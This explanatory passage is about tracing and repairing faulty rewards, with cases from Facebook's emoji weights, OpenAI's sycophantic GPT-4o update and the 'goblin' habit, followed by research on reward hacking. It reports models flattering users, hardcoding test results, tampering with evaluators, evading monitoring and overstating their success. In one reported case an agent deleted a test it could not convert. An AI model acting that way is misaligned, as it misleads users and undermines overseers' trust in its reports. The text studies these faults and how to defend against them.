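1. Watch for signs, such as odd behavior, complaints from users, or a proxy score that rises while a reference judge's score does not.
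2. Trace the behavior to a component of the reward, such as a weight, a criterion or a source of feedback. If the component is a neural network, the tools for describing reward models can help.
3. Change that component.
4. Deal with what the policy has already learned, for example by going back to an earlier version or by training it further on new data.
5. Record the change and the reason for it, so that the people who train the next model know about it.

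Automatic checks can do part of the first step. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems on which cheating was easy, for instance by writing the expected test results into the program. It checked for cheating with hidden tests, a language-model judge, and a detector for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

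Such checks test only for faults that someone already suspects. In the three repairs described below, one at Facebook and two at OpenAI, the early signs included people's impressions that something was wrong.

### Facebook's reaction weights

In 2016, Facebook let users react to posts with five new emoji (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as well as the older "like". From 2017, the algorithm that ranks posts in users' feeds counted each emoji reaction as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), a Washington Post story based on internal documents. Facebook theorized that posts with many emoji reactions kept users more engaged, which was good for business.

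Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the story's headline singles out anger, although all five emoji had the same weight. The fault was that Facebook used one number for five reactions that meant different things, not that it had set out to reward anger. An angry reaction could mean that the user didn't want to see the post. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg even encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, but the formula counted those reactions as a reason to show the posts more widely.

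Suppose that one post gets 300 likes, while another gets 100 likes and 100 angry reactions. If nothing else counted, the first would always score 300, and the score of the second would depend on the weight:

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Score of the second post |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 600 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 500 |
| From 2020 | 1.5 | 250 |
| Later | 0 | 100 |

The second post would rank higher until 2020 and lower after that.

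Facebook staff raised concerns about the emoji weights before the company acted on them. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that a staff member warned early on that the weights could favor controversial posts and inadvertently let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague acknowledged that this was possible. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the value of emoji reactions that year, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. The Hill quotes an employee who called this a victory for caution, because the company would not have to distinguish between emotions. The cut to 1.5 likes came in 2020.

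Facebook also tried to limit the damage without changing the weights. It could halve the score of a post that its algorithms judged to be bad. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of someone's feed (Nieman Lab, 2021). A correction applied after scoring has to be large enough to outweigh what the faulty reward added.

When Facebook finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. The blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* adds that the change had no effect on engagement. If so, the extra points for anger had not been serving even Facebook's business purpose.

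Once the company had decided, the repair was simple, because a new weight directly changes the order of posts. But the fault had lasted for years in a number that people could read and edit, which shows that making a reward readable doesn't ensure that anyone will be willing to correct it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers usually train a chatbot on several reward signals at once, so a fault can come from the balance between them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

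The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

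An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even when no individual signal has become worse. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The main signal still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, so someone who examined only that signal would find nothing wrong.

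OpenAI's tests before the launch gave these results:

- **Fixed test sets**, covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- **An A/B test** with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. When the testers' impressions conflicted with the metrics, the company launched the update because users had responded well.

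The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on them even if its answers are no more useful. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they were not part of the reward.

The test was also short. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but it is slower and noisier to measure, like the north-star metrics that online platforms struggle with.

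OpenAI realized within two days of completing the release that something was wrong. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the effect quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

Restoring an old version has an advantage over correcting the reward and training further. The old policy had never trained on the new mix of signals, so restoring it removed whatever the update had taught. OpenAI could also restore it before knowing which change was to blame, and its May 2 explanation was still only an early assessment. However, users also lost any real improvements in the update.

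OpenAI then said it would consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception, hallucination or personality problems, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### OpenAI's goblins

Restoring an older model is less useful when a fault has built up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few examples. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent,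 which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit became much more obvious a few months later with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply been copying a fashion on the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

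The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined.

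Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the reward just gave high scores on tasks that involved goblins. But it doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" or a playful style that often came with it. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answer and scoring it again would help to distinguish the two. The difference affects the repair, because a reward for the style could encourage another verbal habit after developers had dealt with the overuse of "goblin".

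OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favored goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When the company tested that model in Codex, employees noticed the goblins immediately. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered the new model with the Nerdy personality. The company added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit, but the model keeps the tendency it learned, and the goblins can return if someone removes the instruction.

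| Repair | Early sign | Time to find the cause | What the repair left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's weights | A staff member's warning | About two years to confirm the problem, then longer to act | No model to retrain, but years of distorted feeds |
| GPT-4o | Some testers' unease | About a week for a tentative explanation | An earlier model, without the update's improvements |
| Goblins | Users' complaints and a researcher's request | A few months | A newer model that still had the habit |

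The goblins were by far the least harmful of the three faults, but their repair was the least complete. How hard a fault is to remove seems to depend more on where its effects have spread by the time someone finds the cause than on how serious it is.

### Why behavior can outlast its reward

Suppose a policy writes two equally good answers, one of which mentions a goblin. The old reward scored the goblin answer higher, so training made goblins more common. The corrected reward scores both answers the same, so training no longer favors either, and the policy may keep mentioning goblins about as often as before. To remove the habit, developers need to do something more, such as penalizing mentions of goblins, training on new examples without them, or starting from a policy that never learned the habit.

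The habit can also spread to situations where the faulty reward never applied. OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions rose in those answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 to 4 per hundred Nerdy answers, they might also double from 2 to 4 per ten thousand other answers. This is possible because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The habit therefore remained after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, where it had been most common.

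Developers can then pass the behavior to later models without noticing, because they often train models on answers that earlier models wrote. A search of such data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common in a model's answers, and training on those answers strengthens the habit further. Correcting the reward does not break this loop while the old answers are still in the training data.

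Most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data turned out to be legitimate, so filtering out every mention of an animal would have removed good examples. Flattery is also much harder to search for than a particular word, because it has no fixed vocabulary.

Learning to exploit a faulty reward can also lead to more serious misbehavior. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also did worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct. The blog post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a related experiment, in which training on examples of minor cheating led models to cheat even when that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The post cautions that the models may have recognized they were being tested, which could have affected their behavior. These results are a reason to take a small loophole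 seriously even when the affected tasks are unimportant, and to test a repaired model on other tasks as well.

Developers can respond by penalizing cheating whenever they catch it. But models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, a risk that Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, discusses in lectures that appear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). If detected cheating falls after a penalty, the model may be cheating less, or the detector may be missing more of it. One way to find out is to check the model with a different detector that was not used in training. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question, because Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that misspecified rewards make models' written reasoning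 less useful to monitors.

Developers can also make cheating harder by closing off shortcuts in the training environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the agent's work. The models cheated at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent, and securing the environment reduced cheating by 87.7 percent. If developers do this before training, the policy has fewer chances to learn to cheat. If the policy has already learned to cheat, this removes familiar opportunities but may not remove the tendency to look for others.

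### How common reward hacking is now

The AI security company Gray Swan regularly updates its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares current models. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so developers can't train on them. By early December 2026, it had tested 20 models. The first, second, fourth and fifth rates below come from the tracker, and the others come from Fakti.bg's news report on it, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

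| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even between models from the same company. The low rates show that a very capable model need not cheat often, at least in these scenarios. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities like those in the benchmark, its chance of cheating at least once would be 55 percent at a rate of 0.8 percent and 98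 percent at a rate of 4.1 percent.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use, where opportunities may be rarer or harder to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Not all such behavior comes from a faulty reward, but one would expect it from training that rewards the appearance of a finished task.

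In September 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a less encouraging assessment, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). It concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates for some of the newest models, because a developer can reduce the kinds of cheating that evaluators know how to recognize while other kinds become harder to spot.

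### Keeping a record of the reward

The final step of a repair is to record it, which is easiest if a record of the reward already exists. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a standard document for this in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. Developers already write model cards to describe models and datasheets to describe datasets, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs more, because its risks come from how designers specify the task as well as from what the finished system does.

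A Reward Report records:

- which kinds of feedback the designers took into account
- which performance metrics they considered
- why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate
- what would lead them to update the report after they had seen the system in use

The last item makes the report what Gilbert and colleagues call a "living document". They illustrate reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app that chooses the next video and earns a reward for total watch time. A report on this app might explain why the designers chose watch time and say that they will reconsider if people watch for longer but rate the videos as less worthwhile. Writing down that condition in advance gives someone a reason to collect the ratings and makes a bad result harder to explain away.

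In a 2017 entry in such a report, Facebook could have explained why an emoji reaction was worth five likes and promised a review if one type of reaction turned out to attract misinformation. The company would then have had to carry out that review after its 2019 analysis. But Facebook's staff already had that analysis when the company dropped the proposal to reduce the weights, so an internal document alone might have changed nothing.

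Gilbert and colleagues also intend the reports for outsiders, such as trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. They recommend making the reports part of the external oversight of reinforcement learning in safety-critical areas, so that third parties can audit design choices and people can challenge those choices in court. OpenAI has acknowledged a smaller disclosure failure. It did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it did not describe the changes in enough detail in its release notes. It has since promised to describe known limitations when it announces even small updates.

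The goblin investigation suggests that it is also worth keeping a list of the later datasets that contain a policy's answers and the models trained on those datasets. Developers who discovered a faulty reward would then know immediately which datasets to search and which training runs to consider stopping, though they would still have to find the affected examples.
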